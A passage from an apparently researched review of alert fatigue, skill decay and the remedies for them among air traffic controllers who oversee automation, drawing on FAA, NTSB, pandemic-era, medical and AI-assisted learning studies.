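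In a survey of 26 controllers, 19 said that the false alerts increased their workload and 10 said that the alerts reduced their situation awareness. Nineteen said they usually analysed an alert before acknowledging it. The other seven, or 27 percent, said they usually inhibited the alerts because there were so many. This is the clearest sign of alert fatigue in the studies of controllers, though it relies on self-reports. Inhibiting an alert goes further than responding slowly, because it can also block a true alert later.

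There were no incidents in the eleven months. Diack and colleagues suggest that controllers anticipated conflicts using other, more accurate tools, including one that predicts conflicts from flight plans. That may be so, but the worse an alert system is, the less data there is on how people respond to its valid alerts, and there were only two valid alerts in this period.

The number of alerts alone cannot explain why some of these controllers gave up on them. The whole airspace had less than one alert a day, while the Atlanta centre had one every ten seconds in busy periods. What the alerts were about may matter more. A false alert about two real aircraft on converging tracks draws attention to something a controller might want to watch. *ATC Signaling Systems*, a review for the FAA by Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2020), reports Wickens and colleagues' suggestion that false alerts may sometimes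 even improve awareness. An alert about an aircraft and its own duplicate gives the controller nothing useful to watch, and after a few of them the controller has good reason to expect the next to be the same.

### The accidents

Accident investigations cover cases that field samples miss. In 2006 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, wrote to the FAA about 11 accidents that had made it doubt whether controllers reliably noticed and acted on alerts. In ten of them, an aircraft had apparently flown into the ground while under its pilot's control. The other was a mid-air collision. According to Allendoerfer and colleagues, the board concluded in each case that the controllers either did not see or hear the alert or did not take appropriate action.

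The FAA team found no such failure among 785 alerts, as one should expect given how rare these accidents are. Their 22 facilities produced about 48,000 conflict alerts and altitude warnings in roughly a week, even though the team counted only two hours a day at the en route centres. At that rate, the same facilities would produce some ten million in four years. The 11 accidents happened between 2002 and 2006, so there was about one for every million alerts. A sample of several hundred will almost never contain such a case, so no field study of this size could rule out that alert fatigue contributes to such accidents.

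The accidents also do not prove that frequent false alerts make controllers stop responding. The FAA team said only that fatigue may have contributed. A controller can also miss an alert because the speaker is in the wrong place, because they are dealing with another emergency, or because text on the screen overlaps. And accident files leave out cases where a tired or sceptical controller responded in time.

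Nuisance warnings can also lead an agency to disable an alert. At Guam, the FAA had inhibited the minimum safe altitude warning over almost the whole area around the airport to get rid of them. On 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 hit a hill about three miles short of the runway, and 228 of the 254 people on board died. The NTSB calculated that a working system would have warned the controller about a minute before impact, which was enough time to alert the crew. It blamed the accident mainly on how the captain flew the approach and on the other crew members' failure to monitor it, and it named the inhibited warning as a contributing factor.

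The controllers at Guam could not have ignored a warning, because they received none. The organisation had in effect decided in advance not to respond, and a study of how individual controllers answer alerts would miss this. The decision removed true warnings along with the useless ones, like raising the invented detector's threshold until false alerts and catches both fell to zero.

Aircraft may still collide after a controller responds to an alert. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. In its preliminary report, the NTSB noted that a conflict alert could be heard in the background about 20 seconds before impact, while the controller was asking the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight. The controller then told the crew to pass behind the jet, which counts as a response to the alert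 under the FAA team's method.

The NTSB's later finding on the cause focused on the airspace. The FAA had placed a helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path, and the system relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. This finding does not fit the explanation that controllers had stopped responding to alerts. Where aircraft routinely pass close to each other, an alert is a poor guide to which encounters will end badly. The controller's usual response, reminding pilots to look out for the other aircraft, works only if they are looking at the right one. Counting responses would not reveal this problem, because someone also has to judge whether each response was enough.

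### Missing standards

Controllers had used alerts daily for decades, but the FAA still had little guidance on what makes a good one. In a 2020 review, Ruskin and colleagues reported that the agency had a few standards for alarms and alerts, but no handbook or guide on how to design them, fit them into air traffic systems or train people to use them. Thirteen years earlier, Allendoerfer and colleagues had urged the FAA to deal with nuisance alerts. At that time, there were some detailed standards for text size, text contrast and the loudness of sounds. The alert displays appeared to meet many of these, although nobody had formally tested this. A display could meet all such standards even if nine in ten of its alerts were useless.

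The review was the first part of a five-year project to fill the gap. In the second part, Ruskin and colleagues analysed 370 incident reports from 2015 to 2020, interviewed former controllers, and proposed four priority levels, from immediate danger down to equipment faults. They also looked for a minimum acceptable reliability. Two reviews of experiments had found that aids start to improve performance at around 70 percent reliability, but the more recent one cautioned that no single figure suits every kind of work. Each organisation would have to find its own figure by testing people on the actual task.

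*Signal Design Handbook* (Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin, 2025) sets out 15 properties of an alert for controllers and designers to score together, including how disruptive the alert is, whether the controller can suppress it, and how accurate controllers believe it to be. The handbook is a proposal and does not represent the FAA's views. It suggests that the agency consider the method for future versions of its design standard. It also distinguishes an alarm, which demands immediate action, from an alert, which leaves time to think, but notes that air traffic control has not adopted this distinction.

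The handbook also notes that American ground systems give controllers no way to record that they have seen and acted on a danger. The software therefore cannot hold back the alert while it keeps monitoring the two aircraft, so a controller who has already turned one of them away may still get it. This helps explain the 2007 results.

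## Do people lose skills when automation does the work?

An alert is useful only to a controller who can still work out what to do about it. Most of the controllers in the studies so far had that skill because they separated traffic themselves every working day. A controller who has spent ten years approving a machine's solutions may have lost it. There is little direct evidence on whether this happens to controllers, though writers on automation often treat it as an established fact. Nobody appears to have published a study that measured controllers' manual skills before a machine took over a task and again years later.

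*Competence retention in safety-critical professions* (2020), a review of research since 2010, found 40 studies of how well people in dangerous work keep their competence, 39 in medicine and one in aviation. Ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone (2022), of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, studied the question for controllers in *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling* and called their work a preliminary study.

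People use "losing skills" to describe different problems. A controller who struggles to take over from a machine may have lost a skill through lack of practice, which psychologists call skill decay. A younger controller may never have learned the skill, because the machine already did that work during training. A fully skilled controller may also struggle because they don't know the current traffic, which can happen when people monitor instead of control. A controller who has lost track of the traffic needs a few minutes with the display, while one who is out of practice needs a refresher and one who never learned the skill needs the original training.

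Losing track of automated flights can be mistaken for losing skill. In a Delft simulation, six controllers could hand individual flights to an automated system, and they seemed to pay less attention to the flights they had handed over. De Rooij, Tisza and colleagues (2022) suspected in *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* that these flights were no longer part of the controllers' mental picture. That makes a conflict with such a flight harder to solve, even though the controllers had not forgotten how to solve conflicts.

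### Bainbridge's argument

The classic case for worrying about skill loss is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper by a psychologist at University College London. It mainly discusses chemical plants and similar industries, where operators watch automatic controls and take over when something goes wrong.

Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator to monitor the machine and do the tasks nobody could specify in advance. The operator takes over when something has already gone wrong at the plant, and so needs more skill than average. But operators used to practice by doing the routine work that the machine now does.

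Bainbridge argued that after a long period of monitoring, an expert operator may perform like a beginner. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new level of output with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. The former expert also can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from clumsy corrections.

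Operators can lose knowledge as well as skill. People most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results, which classroom teaching can't replace. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. If so, an early trial of automation will look better than the same system does later. If 5 of a centre's 100 controllers retire and are replaced each year, half the staff will have learned the job with the new tool after ten years.

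More reliable automation makes skill loss worse, because it leaves people less to practise on. Suppose a controller solves 6,000 conflicts a year by hand, and a machine then takes over all but the one in 1,000 that it cannot handle. The controller now solves six a year. If engineers make the machine ten times more reliable, the controller solves one every 20 months. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training.

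This claim rests more on reasoning than on evidence, and its premises do not always hold. Automation sometimes leaves people easy cases. For example, a conflict aid may miss a simple conflict because somebody typed in the wrong height. Some aids also preserve practice, since a controller who uses medium-term conflict detection still devises every solution.

*Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* distinguishes two ways of using an automated agent. In the first, the agent controls the sector and the controller steps in when it proposes something inappropriate. In the second, the controller runs the sector and the agent makes recommendations. The warnings about skill loss that the study cites concern the first. But Bainbridge also thought that people who follow a computer's advice get no practice in thinking and react more slowly than people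 who work out the actions themselves. On this view, a controller with full authority also risks losing skills by usually accepting a resolution advisory before thinking of a solution.

### Controllers in the pandemic

When air traffic collapsed in 2020, controllers suddenly lost much of their practice. By the end of March, Vienna's airport had about 30 take-offs and landings instead of the usual 800. *The risk of Skill Degradation during the Covid-19 Crisis for Austro Control* (Vink, 2020) reviewed more than 30 pieces of research and expert opinion for the Austrian air traffic provider and estimated which skills would fade first.

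| Skill | Estimated time without use before it fades |
|---|---|
| Newly learned procedures | 2 weeks to 2 months or more |
| Complicated procedures, such as standing agreements with many conditions | 3 to 6 months or more |
| Rare technical procedures, such as stacking aircraft in holding patterns | 3 to 6 months or more |
| Muscle memory for the equipment | 6 to 9 months or more |
| Core job skills | 12 months or more |

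Vink expected tower controllers to lose skills first, then approach controllers, and finally those handling cruising traffic. This order is an informed guess, since most of the research came from the armed forces, medicine and laboratory experiments with students, and Vink drew partly on his own experience as a naval commander.

For *The Effect to Human Performance and Wellbeing of Air Traffic Management*, Vink (2021) surveyed Austrian controllers in July 2020 and got 94 replies, a 28 percent response rate. Forty percent of respondents were worried about skill fade. From this survey, incident reports and a later survey of engineers, Vink concluded that technical skills had not degraded, although confidence had.

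That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Nobody tested the controllers' skills. The paper reports that 89 percent believed they had continued to perform highly and safely, but only 58 percent rated their performance high or very high. The larger figure seems to include those who chose the middle of the scale. The survey also took place about four months after traffic fell, when, by Vink's own estimate, core skills should still have been intact. Human error contributed to incidents about as often as usual in the second half of 2020, but with so few aircraft, weaker skills would seldom have led to an incident. Some of the reports did attribute an error to being "rusty" after a long absence.

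Other controllers were less confident. In a survey of 56 controllers at three airports in one European country, 78 percent agreed at least somewhat that their skills might have declined. This is consistent with the Austrian figure, because someone can think their skills have slipped a little without worrying about it. Neither survey can show how large any decline was. The *Safety Issue Report* (2021) from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, warned that people at every level of experience may overestimate how well they have kept their skills.

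The pandemic is also an imperfect model of automation. Controllers still made every decision, but about fewer aircraft, so they mainly lost practice with dense traffic. Automation can take away the decisions while the traffic stays dense. Traffic also returned gradually after the pandemic, which let controllers regain their skills as the work grew, whereas the work comes back all at once when automation fails. Some controllers were also retrained before traffic recovered, as NATS, the main British provider, describes in *Getting ready for regeneration* (2021).

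Licensing rules measure controllers' practice in hours. Controllers usually have to work a minimum number to stay qualified for a position, and the lack of traffic made this harder in 2020 and 2021. *Minimum Hours in Position*, an explanatory article, lists people who may have trouble keeping up, including managers who keep their licences, controllers who divide their time between several positions, and instructors, who don't practise a controller's skills while watching a trainee handle live traffic. People who watch a machine don't practise those skills either, so if an operator counts hours of supervising automation as practice, controllers can meet the requirement without having solved a conflict themselves.

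### Outages and the return to manual work

Equipment failures are a poor test of manual skill because operators usually respond by cutting traffic. *System-Based Licence Policy Review* (2025), from the international controllers' federation IFATCA, describes several recent cases. In one, the British flight planning system shut down in August 2023 after it received a flight plan with two different waypoints of the same name. Staff processed flight plans by hand, which was much slower, and airlines cancelled about 2,000 flights. Safety depended on reducing traffic to what people could manage, and the manual work was mostly data entry rather than keeping aircraft apart.

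In other cases the operator stopped all traffic. Edinburgh Airport grounded all flights during a system failure in December 2024. In August 2024, Brașov airport in Romania, whose controllers work from a remote centre, suspended flights until the next morning after the centre lost its video of the airfield.

On 28 April 2025, controllers in Philadelphia who guide aircraft to and from Newark lost radar and radio for up to 90 seconds. Manual skill was of little use because the controllers could not see the aircraft or speak to the crews. An outage like this tests whether the organisation has a working backup and leaves enough space between aircraft. A bad result does not show whether controllers have lost skills.

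Controllers surveyed for *The impact of air traffic management automation on the human performance*, a thesis on aviation law (Hendrikse, 2025), reported that automation failures greatly increase their workload. But failures would increase workload even for controllers in perfect practice, because there is suddenly more to do. To detect skill decay in an outage, researchers would have to compare controllers who had recently practised manual work with controllers who had not, in the same failure and the same traffic, which is possible only in a simulator.

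### Evidence from pilots and doctors

Research in other fields gives a better idea of how skills fade. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), the standard summary, is a meta-analysis of 189 results from 53 articles. People showed little loss immediately after training, but performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse after more than a year without practice. At that point, an average person would do worse than about nine in ten people did at the end of training. People retained physical tasks better than cognitive ones. But many of the studies tested people who had learned a task once and then left it, and a controller with 15 years' experience would probably lose less.

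Airline pilots are closer to controllers because they are experienced and use automation every day. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

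*Flying the Needles* (2016) is less reassuring about hand-flying. It tested 126 airline pilots as they flew an instrument approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less accurate than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The two studies' results are compatible, since a skill can become less precise and still be good enough to land safely. But neither study measured the same pilots before and after years of automated flight, so differences between the pilots could explain part of each result.

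The most direct evidence on automated advice comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software to mark suspected growths on the video during a colonoscopy. In the three months before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 percent among the 648 patients examined without the software.

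A fall of six percentage points is worrying because doctors normally remove these growths. But the study was observational, and *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) warns that such evidence alone cannot separate a loss of skill from changes in effort, patient mix or other conditions. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The centres also did many more examinations in the later period, including those with the software, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired.

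Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may have got used to letting it direct their eyes, and searched less thoroughly when it was off, rather than lost their skill. Three months is very little time for specialists who were still examining patients constantly to forget what an adenoma looks like. A change in search habits would resemble what happened in Bowden and colleagues' experiment, where people missed conflicts when the highlighting failed. Doctors who knew about the problem might regain the habit of searching within days, while a lost skill would take longer to rebuild. Nobody has yet reported whether the doctors recovered, or how quickly.

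### Skills that newcomers never learn

Student controllers offer some evidence on whether early use of automation prevents people from learning the manual work. *The Effects of Early Training with Automation Tools* (Battiste, Choi and colleagues, 2013) followed 24 students through a 16-week radar course in California. For the first eight weeks, one group worked traffic in which 75 percent of aircraft could receive clearances by data link and had automated conflict alerts. In the other group's traffic, either 25 percent of aircraft or none had this equipment. Both groups then trained with half the aircraft equipped.

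Halfway through, the students with more automation gave 42 percent of their altitude clearances by voice, compared with 56 percent in the other group. By the final exam, the figures were 59 and 55 percent. Early automation had not made the students dependent on it, apparently because they discovered that speaking was faster. But these figures measure which tool the students preferred, not how well they could work without automation. All the students also controlled some aircraft by voice throughout, so none went without manual practice.

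In *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control Novices in Conflict Detection*, Borst, Visser and colleagues trained 16 engineering students for two days, half of them with a display that showed which headings and speeds would lead to a conflict. The two groups then performed about equally well on an ordinary radar display without this aid. But the analysis included only seven people per group, so the experiment could have detected only a very large difference.

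Students who trained with the special display learned to steer aircraft just past the edge of a conflict and turn them back at the earliest moment. They kept using this method without the display, even though it depended on information they no longer had, and they often turned aircraft back too early and had to correct them. In a drone simulator, novices who had automated help during part of their training also did worse later on an unfamiliar landing than those who had trained without it.

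Experiments with language models have found similar effects in other kinds of learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary school students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that offered hints prepared by teachers, or no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent, but on a later test without help, the students who had used it scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without AI. The version with hints raised practice scores even more and did little or no harm to test scores.

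In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, without the assistant, that half averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the programming skill most like an overseer's. Some people who had the assistant still did well, notably those who asked it to explain things.

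Both experiments are randomised, so they are better evidence of cause than the studies of pilots and doctors. But they cover only a few hours of learning, and participants were tested soon afterwards. Someone who uses an adviser for years might eventually pick up what these learners missed, or might never need to. Still, the experiments show that doing good work with an adviser doesn't prove that someone has learned the skill. An organisation that qualifies new overseers by how well they perform with the adviser's help could pass people who cannot do or check the work alone.

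### Which parts of an overseer's skill are most exposed?

Specialists disagree about which skills fade first. EASA expects procedural skills to fade fastest, especially for procedures with many steps, and thinks complex skills last better if people have practised them thoroughly and use them together. Arthur and colleagues found that cognitive skills decline more than physical ones, and the pilots in the simulator had the most trouble with thinking. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (2022), a review of 58 studies, also suggests that skills for cognitively complex tasks might decay faster, depending on the task.

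Some of this disagreement is about definitions, since remembering a long procedure is itself a cognitive task. More important, a skill's type may matter less than whether the job still exercises it. Airline pilots still take off and usually land by hand, which gives them some practice with the controls, but they seldom need to work out their position without a map. Likewise, a controller who receives resolution advisories and speaks the clearances still uses the radio all day, but may stop searching the traffic for conflicts and devising solutions.

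The skills most at risk for an overseer are probably finding problems that nobody has pointed out and working out answers from the original information. Overseers also need these skills to catch an adviser's mistakes. An overseer who no longer has an independent idea of the right answer can reject advice that looks absurd, but has little basis for rejecting advice that is plausible and wrong.

A decline in skill may also go unnoticed when conditions are easy. EASA notes that people who are out of practice may still do a task correctly but with more effort, which leaves less capacity for everything else. A controller might solve a conflict in a quiet exercise but be overwhelmed by the same conflict in busy traffic. Less experienced people are at greater risk. The competence review found that newcomers who didn't practise after their first training lost skills faster than those who did.

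Instructors and assessors may lose skills too. EASA was concerned that this was happening in 2020 and 2021 for lack of traffic and trainees. If it happens across a whole profession, the people who set the standard will have lost the same skills as the people they assess, and may keep passing them despite the decline.

It is unclear how long this takes. In the experiments that the 2022 review covers, an average of 17 weeks passed between training and testing, and the longest interval was three years. The evidence on pilots and doctors does not settle the question either. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity* finds no study that isolates the effect of a change in the amount of practice on a person's later ability to detect errors unaided, or that measures how long retraining takes to restore that ability.

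### Is an unused skill worth keeping?

Controllers have given up skills before without obvious harm. Few would now want to identify every aircraft by asking its pilot to turn, and in the FAA's simulations controllers worked as well without paper strips as with them. In a working paper on AI, IFATCA (2025) asks whether other skills that were once critical will become less important. The federation is more cautious in its licensing paper, which lists solving conflicts by hand and making decisions under pressure as skills controllers will need when AI fails, but includes no measurements of their decline.

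One reason to keep a skill is to be able to do the work if the machine stops. How much skill this takes depends on whether the work can stop too. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, but noted that nobody can shut down an aircraft in flight. Still, controllers don't have to keep a full schedule going by hand. If each aircraft spends 15 minutes in a sector and no more may enter, the sector will be empty after 15 minutes. Getting those aircraft out safely takes less skill than running the sector by hand all day, but controllers would need that skill immediately, when traffic is heaviest.

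The other reason to keep skills is to judge the machine while it is working, and skill helps here only if a person can judge the result. Bainbridge saw a contradiction in asking people to check a computer that decides faster and weighs more factors than they can. Nobody can follow such decisions step by step, so the person can only judge whether the outcome is acceptable. For air traffic this may often be enough. A controller can check that a suggested turn keeps the aircraft apart without being able to show that it is the most efficient turn available. Being able to check separation is therefore more useful to an overseer than being able to find the best route.

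Practising to keep a skill takes time, and people who practise on real cases may do worse than they would with the machine. A doctor who stays in practice by examining some patients without the software might miss growths that it would have marked.

Suppose an AI adviser makes 20 dangerous errors a year, and overseers who are out of practice catch 10 of them. If regular practice would raise that to 18, it would prevent eight failures a year and is probably worth a lot of time. If it would raise the number only to 11, the organisation should look for a better safeguard. No study of controllers has measured this difference, so an organisation that wants to know it has to test its own people with and without practice.

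## Which measures keep controllers attentive and in practice?

Controllers who only watch tend to lose track of heavy traffic, and those who stop solving conflicts may lose the skill. Researchers have tried several remedies that keep the automation but change how people work with it. Some trials used working controllers and others used students and university staff, who have no professional habits to lose. The trials also measured different outcomes, and a remedy that lowers workload ratings may not help a controller catch a conflict the software missed.

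### Automation that hands work back

Adaptive automation changes the machine's share of the work during a shift. It can return tasks to a controller who has too little to do, or take tasks from one who has too much. The simplest version would follow a clock, for instance returning the sector to manual control for ten minutes every hour. Controllers would all get regular practice, but the manual period might begin just as traffic peaked, so researchers have looked for better triggers.

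In *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019) tested a system that adjusted automation to the alertness of 14 working Italian controllers. The controllers supervised simulated arrivals and departures near an airport while software did most of the work. Scalp electrodes and an eye tracker measured each controller's alertness, since brain activity shifts towards slower rhythms as people become less alert. When alertness fell, the system reduced the automation and the controller had to do more by hand, such as taking on each new aircraft.

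Each controller worked one scenario with an adaptive system and one with the automation fixed at its highest level. Long periods of high automation reduced alertness, and the adaptive system kept the controllers more involved. Performance and the controllers' own ratings supported the brain and eye measurements.

Those other measures matter because the system used the same brain signals to decide when to hand work back, so the signals are not independent evidence. The scenarios also contained very few conflicts, so they were a weak test of whether more alert controllers catch more of them. The trial compared the adaptive system only with the highest level of automation. A fixed lower level, or handing work back at set times, might have kept controllers just as alert without electrodes.

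Other designs use adaptive automation to reduce overload. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* describes a trial with 12 student controllers in Toulouse, in which extra aids switched on when brain signals indicated high workload. The aids came on mostly in demanding periods, and the students' workload fell. In easier periods the aids stayed off, so the students still had enough to do.

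The two designs can call for opposite actions when a tired controller is working heavy traffic. A system that responds to low alertness would return tasks to the controller, while one that responds to high workload would take tasks away. In a study by Griffiths and colleagues, fatigue and workload each made students more likely to miss a conflict, so a designer who combines the two triggers has to decide which takes priority.

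Workload is also a late signal, because it rises only after trouble has started. IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Automation Based on Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making*, tried to intervene earlier by monitoring for poor decisions. In an earlier study they cite, participants' own instructions created at least one extra conflict in 120 of 400 runs. In the 2017 design, a decision counted as bad if it increased the number of aircraft pairs on course to lose separation within five minutes. After one, two or three bad decisions, depending on the version, the software gave resolution advisories for 30 seconds. Each advisory took effect after 15 seconds unless the participant rejected it.

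The participants were 18 students and staff at Delft University of Technology. With the strictest version, which stepped in after a single bad decision, they had significantly fewer conflicts than when working by hand. The median number of conflict alerts per run fell from two to zero. But workload did not fall significantly, and more of it came from frustration. Participants sometimes planned two or three instructions ahead, and the advice got in the way because it didn't take their plans into account. They issued fewer turn instructions, but accepting and rejecting advice used up the actions this saved.

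This trial measured what happened to the traffic, so its result means more than a change in ratings would. However, the aid took over just when participants had made a mistake, so it may have deprived them of practice in correcting mistakes. A design like this could make traffic safer now but leave people less able to manage it without the aid.

### Questions during quiet periods

Another way to keep supervisors engaged is to ask them questions about the traffic. In *Situation Awareness Prompts*, Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022) showed participants a yes-or-no question beside the radar display roughly every 100 seconds. Participants had 30 seconds to answer, and a counter kept score. Easy questions were about facts, such as whether a certain aircraft was a heavy type. Harder ones were about the future, such as how soon a conflict between two aircraft would become critical. Participants had to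 look at the traffic to answer, which was supposed to prepare them to take over.

Eight students and staff at Delft, none of them controllers, supervised a fully automated sector for 7 or 29 minutes while answering easier or harder questions. An alarm then signalled that the automation had failed, and they had to separate the traffic by hand. Their workload jumped, but less so after the harder questions, especially when the failure came after 29 minutes.

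The harder questions improved the rating but produced no measurable gain in how people controlled the traffic. Nobody lost separation with either set of questions, and neither the number of instructions people gave nor the time conflict alerts stayed on differed significantly. The rating is also hard to interpret, because harder questions may have made supervision itself more demanding, which would shrink the jump at takeover without making the takeover easier. The experiment had no run without questions, so it cannot show that either set is better than none. It also did not test whether prompts help people notice a silent failure, because an alarm announced the failure.

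At that rate, a controller would face about 36 questions an hour, nearly twice the number of conflict alerts in the busy en route sectors of the FAA's alert study. If each question took ten seconds, the controller would spend six minutes of every hour answering. The questions also direct the controller's attention to particular aircraft, so they could draw it away from a conflict elsewhere, as highlighting did when it failed.

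Kim and colleagues concluded that their tool was probably too distracting for a working control room, and that it neither explained the automation nor let people practise controlling traffic. They thought it might suit training, where the automation could demonstrate good control while the tool's questions drew trainees' attention to the important details.

### Sharing out the flights

Most aids do one part of the controller's job for every flight, but researchers at Delft and the Maastricht centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over the Benelux countries and north-western Germany, have proposed having the machine do the whole job for some flights. In de Rooij and colleagues' 2022 version, the machine would handle the simple flights and the controller the complex ones. Controllers would stay in practice because they would still find and solve difficult conflicts every day. They would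 remain responsible for all the traffic and could take back any flight.

The arrangement creates a new problem, the mixed conflict, in which the machine directs one aircraft and the controller the other. De Rooij and colleagues describe three ways to handle it:

- The controller solves the conflict by hand, or gives the second flight to the machine as well. This keeps the decision with a person, but the controller has to catch up on a flight that he or she may not have been following.
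- The machine suggests a solution. If the suggestion involves the controller's own flight, the machine should act only with the controller's consent.
- The machine steers its own aircraft around the controller's. This takes the least human effort, but moving the other aircraft might have been more efficient.

Mixed conflicts could be common. If a sector contains 20 flights and the machine directs half of them, 100 of the 190 possible pairs are mixed. If the machine directs 16 flights, 64 pairs are mixed, and only 6 consist of two flights that the controller directs. In that case, if conflicts were spread evenly over the pairs, the controller would have sole charge of about 3 percent of conflicts and would get little practice. The choice of which flights the machine directs therefore matters a great deal.

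*Flight Allocation in Shared Human-Automation en-Route* (de Rooij, Borst and colleagues, 2021) describes how the six professional controllers in the earlier Delft simulation decided which flights to delegate to the automation. They trusted the automation and delegated most of the traffic, but mostly ignored its suggestions about which flights to hand over. They typically gave a flight a direct path without conflicts before delegating it, and kept flights that needed a change of height or an unusual route. They still did much of the thinking, but seemed to pay less attention to flights after delegating them. An organisation that wants controllers to stay in practice probably can't leave the division of flights entirely to them.

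Later experiments looked for a better rule for dividing flights between controllers and automation. In the doctoral thesis *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, De Rooij (2025) reports that most of the participating Maastricht controllers rejected a geographical split, in which the machine handles one area and a person handles the next. They preferred to divide flights by how much each one interacts with others. In the final and most realistic experiment, this method was slightly more efficient than a simpler division by traffic flow. Controllers also largely agreed on which flights were very simple or very complex, so the rule may not need adjusting for each person.

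De Rooij found that the machine should be able to give the same instructions as a controller and follow the same agreements with neighbouring centres. Otherwise it creates mixed conflicts that a person would have avoided. The benefits so far are in preference and efficiency. They don't establish whether controllers would notice when the machine mishandles one of its own flights, and controllers might miss such errors because they pay less attention to those flights.

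### Displays that show reasons and limits

A display can help people judge automated advice by explaining what the automation is doing and why, or by showing the information behind the advice clearly enough for people to check it themselves. Wickens argues that such transparency could reduce the harm from a failure with little loss of the automation's benefit. Automating less would also reduce the harm, but would give up some of the benefit.

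The best evidence for this comes from the Singapore experiments, in which a side view of the traffic helped people with air traffic control experience when a resolution advisory was wrong. *Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display* (Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the resolution aid improved performance by 13.7 percent compared with manual work and cut workload by 46.4 percent. When the aid first failed, the side view offset the loss of performance by 30 percent. *Transparency and Conflict Resolution Automation Reliability in Air Traffic Control* (Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues, 2017) reports that the aid and the side view benefited both novices and professional controllers.

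These results are stronger evidence than most because they show what people did when the advice was wrong. But the display was well suited to this kind of error, since a side view makes it easy to see when a climb or descent leads into other traffic. The display would not help with an error caused by a wrong flight plan if it used the same plan.

Explaining the machine's reasoning has worked less well. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues gave resolution advisories to 34 working controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results from 32. One version showed only the suggested heading. A second added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict, and a third also explained in words how far apart the solution would keep the aircraft. The amount of explanation had no significant overall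 effect on whether controllers accepted the advice, how well they said they understood it, how hard they worked or how fast they responded. If anything, controllers responded less favourably when they got more explanation.

The explanation showed the software's target distance. Controllers who preferred a similar distance tended to respond well to it, while those who preferred a different one had a clearer reason to change the advice. Westin and colleagues concluded that explanations should help people make an informed decision, which may be to disagree. An explanation that makes everyone accept more advice could do harm. The experiment did not include deliberately unsafe advice, so it cannot show whether explanations help controllers catch it.

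A transparent display may also fail to leave people with better skills. In a study by Borst and colleagues, students who had trained with a similar diagram did no better than others once it was removed. They also tended to hesitate more, although this occasionally helped them solve an unfamiliar conflict. Borst and colleagues thought such reflection might be healthy in a learner, but a working controller has to be decisive.

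### Practising failures

Training could include failures of the aid, so that people learn from experience that it can be wrong, but one failure may not be enough. A researcher quoted by General Aviation News (2009) had expected people to become more cautious after seeing the automation fail, so she gave them a second scenario in which it failed again. Those with higher levels of automation still had poorer awareness and were slower to notice the second failure.

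The lesson people take from a failure may matter more than the surprise. In the FAA's traffic flow experiment, eight novices who had learned how a tool worked and when to trust it did better under high workload than eight who had not. Someone who knows that a conflict aid depends on typed-in heights can check those heights first, while someone who knows only that the aid sometimes fails has to suspect everything, which nobody can keep up for long.

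Exercises also need to include failures that trainees have to notice for themselves, such as one conflict missing from an otherwise correct list. A blank screen lets them practise taking over, but people who train only for such obvious failures may be no better prepared to spot a missing conflict.

Regular simulator sessions with unusual events address skill decay. A controller left with only six conflicts a year to solve by hand, as in the earlier example, could solve 20 in a simulator in one afternoon. The Austrian estimates from the pandemic suggested that skill in rare technical procedures starts to fade after three to six months without use, so a yearly session would come too late for some of them.

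These estimates support the case for practice, but they do not measure how much skill a session restores or how long the benefit lasts. An organisation could find out by testing controllers on the same kind of problem before the session, straight afterwards and again some months later.

The main drawback of extra simulator training is the staff time it takes. If 100 controllers each spend two extra days a year in the simulator, the centre loses 200 working days, roughly one controller's annual work. Centres that already hold competence checks in simulators, as the Swedish one does, could add unusual events to those checks, which would take less extra time.

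The simulator may also be the right place for tools that are too annoying to use on duty, because an interruption does little harm in training and a trainee can stop to discuss a mistake. Kim and colleagues suggested using their questions there. IJtsma and colleagues used their adaptive aid in training, where participants showed they were ready for the experiment by managing the traffic without triggering it.

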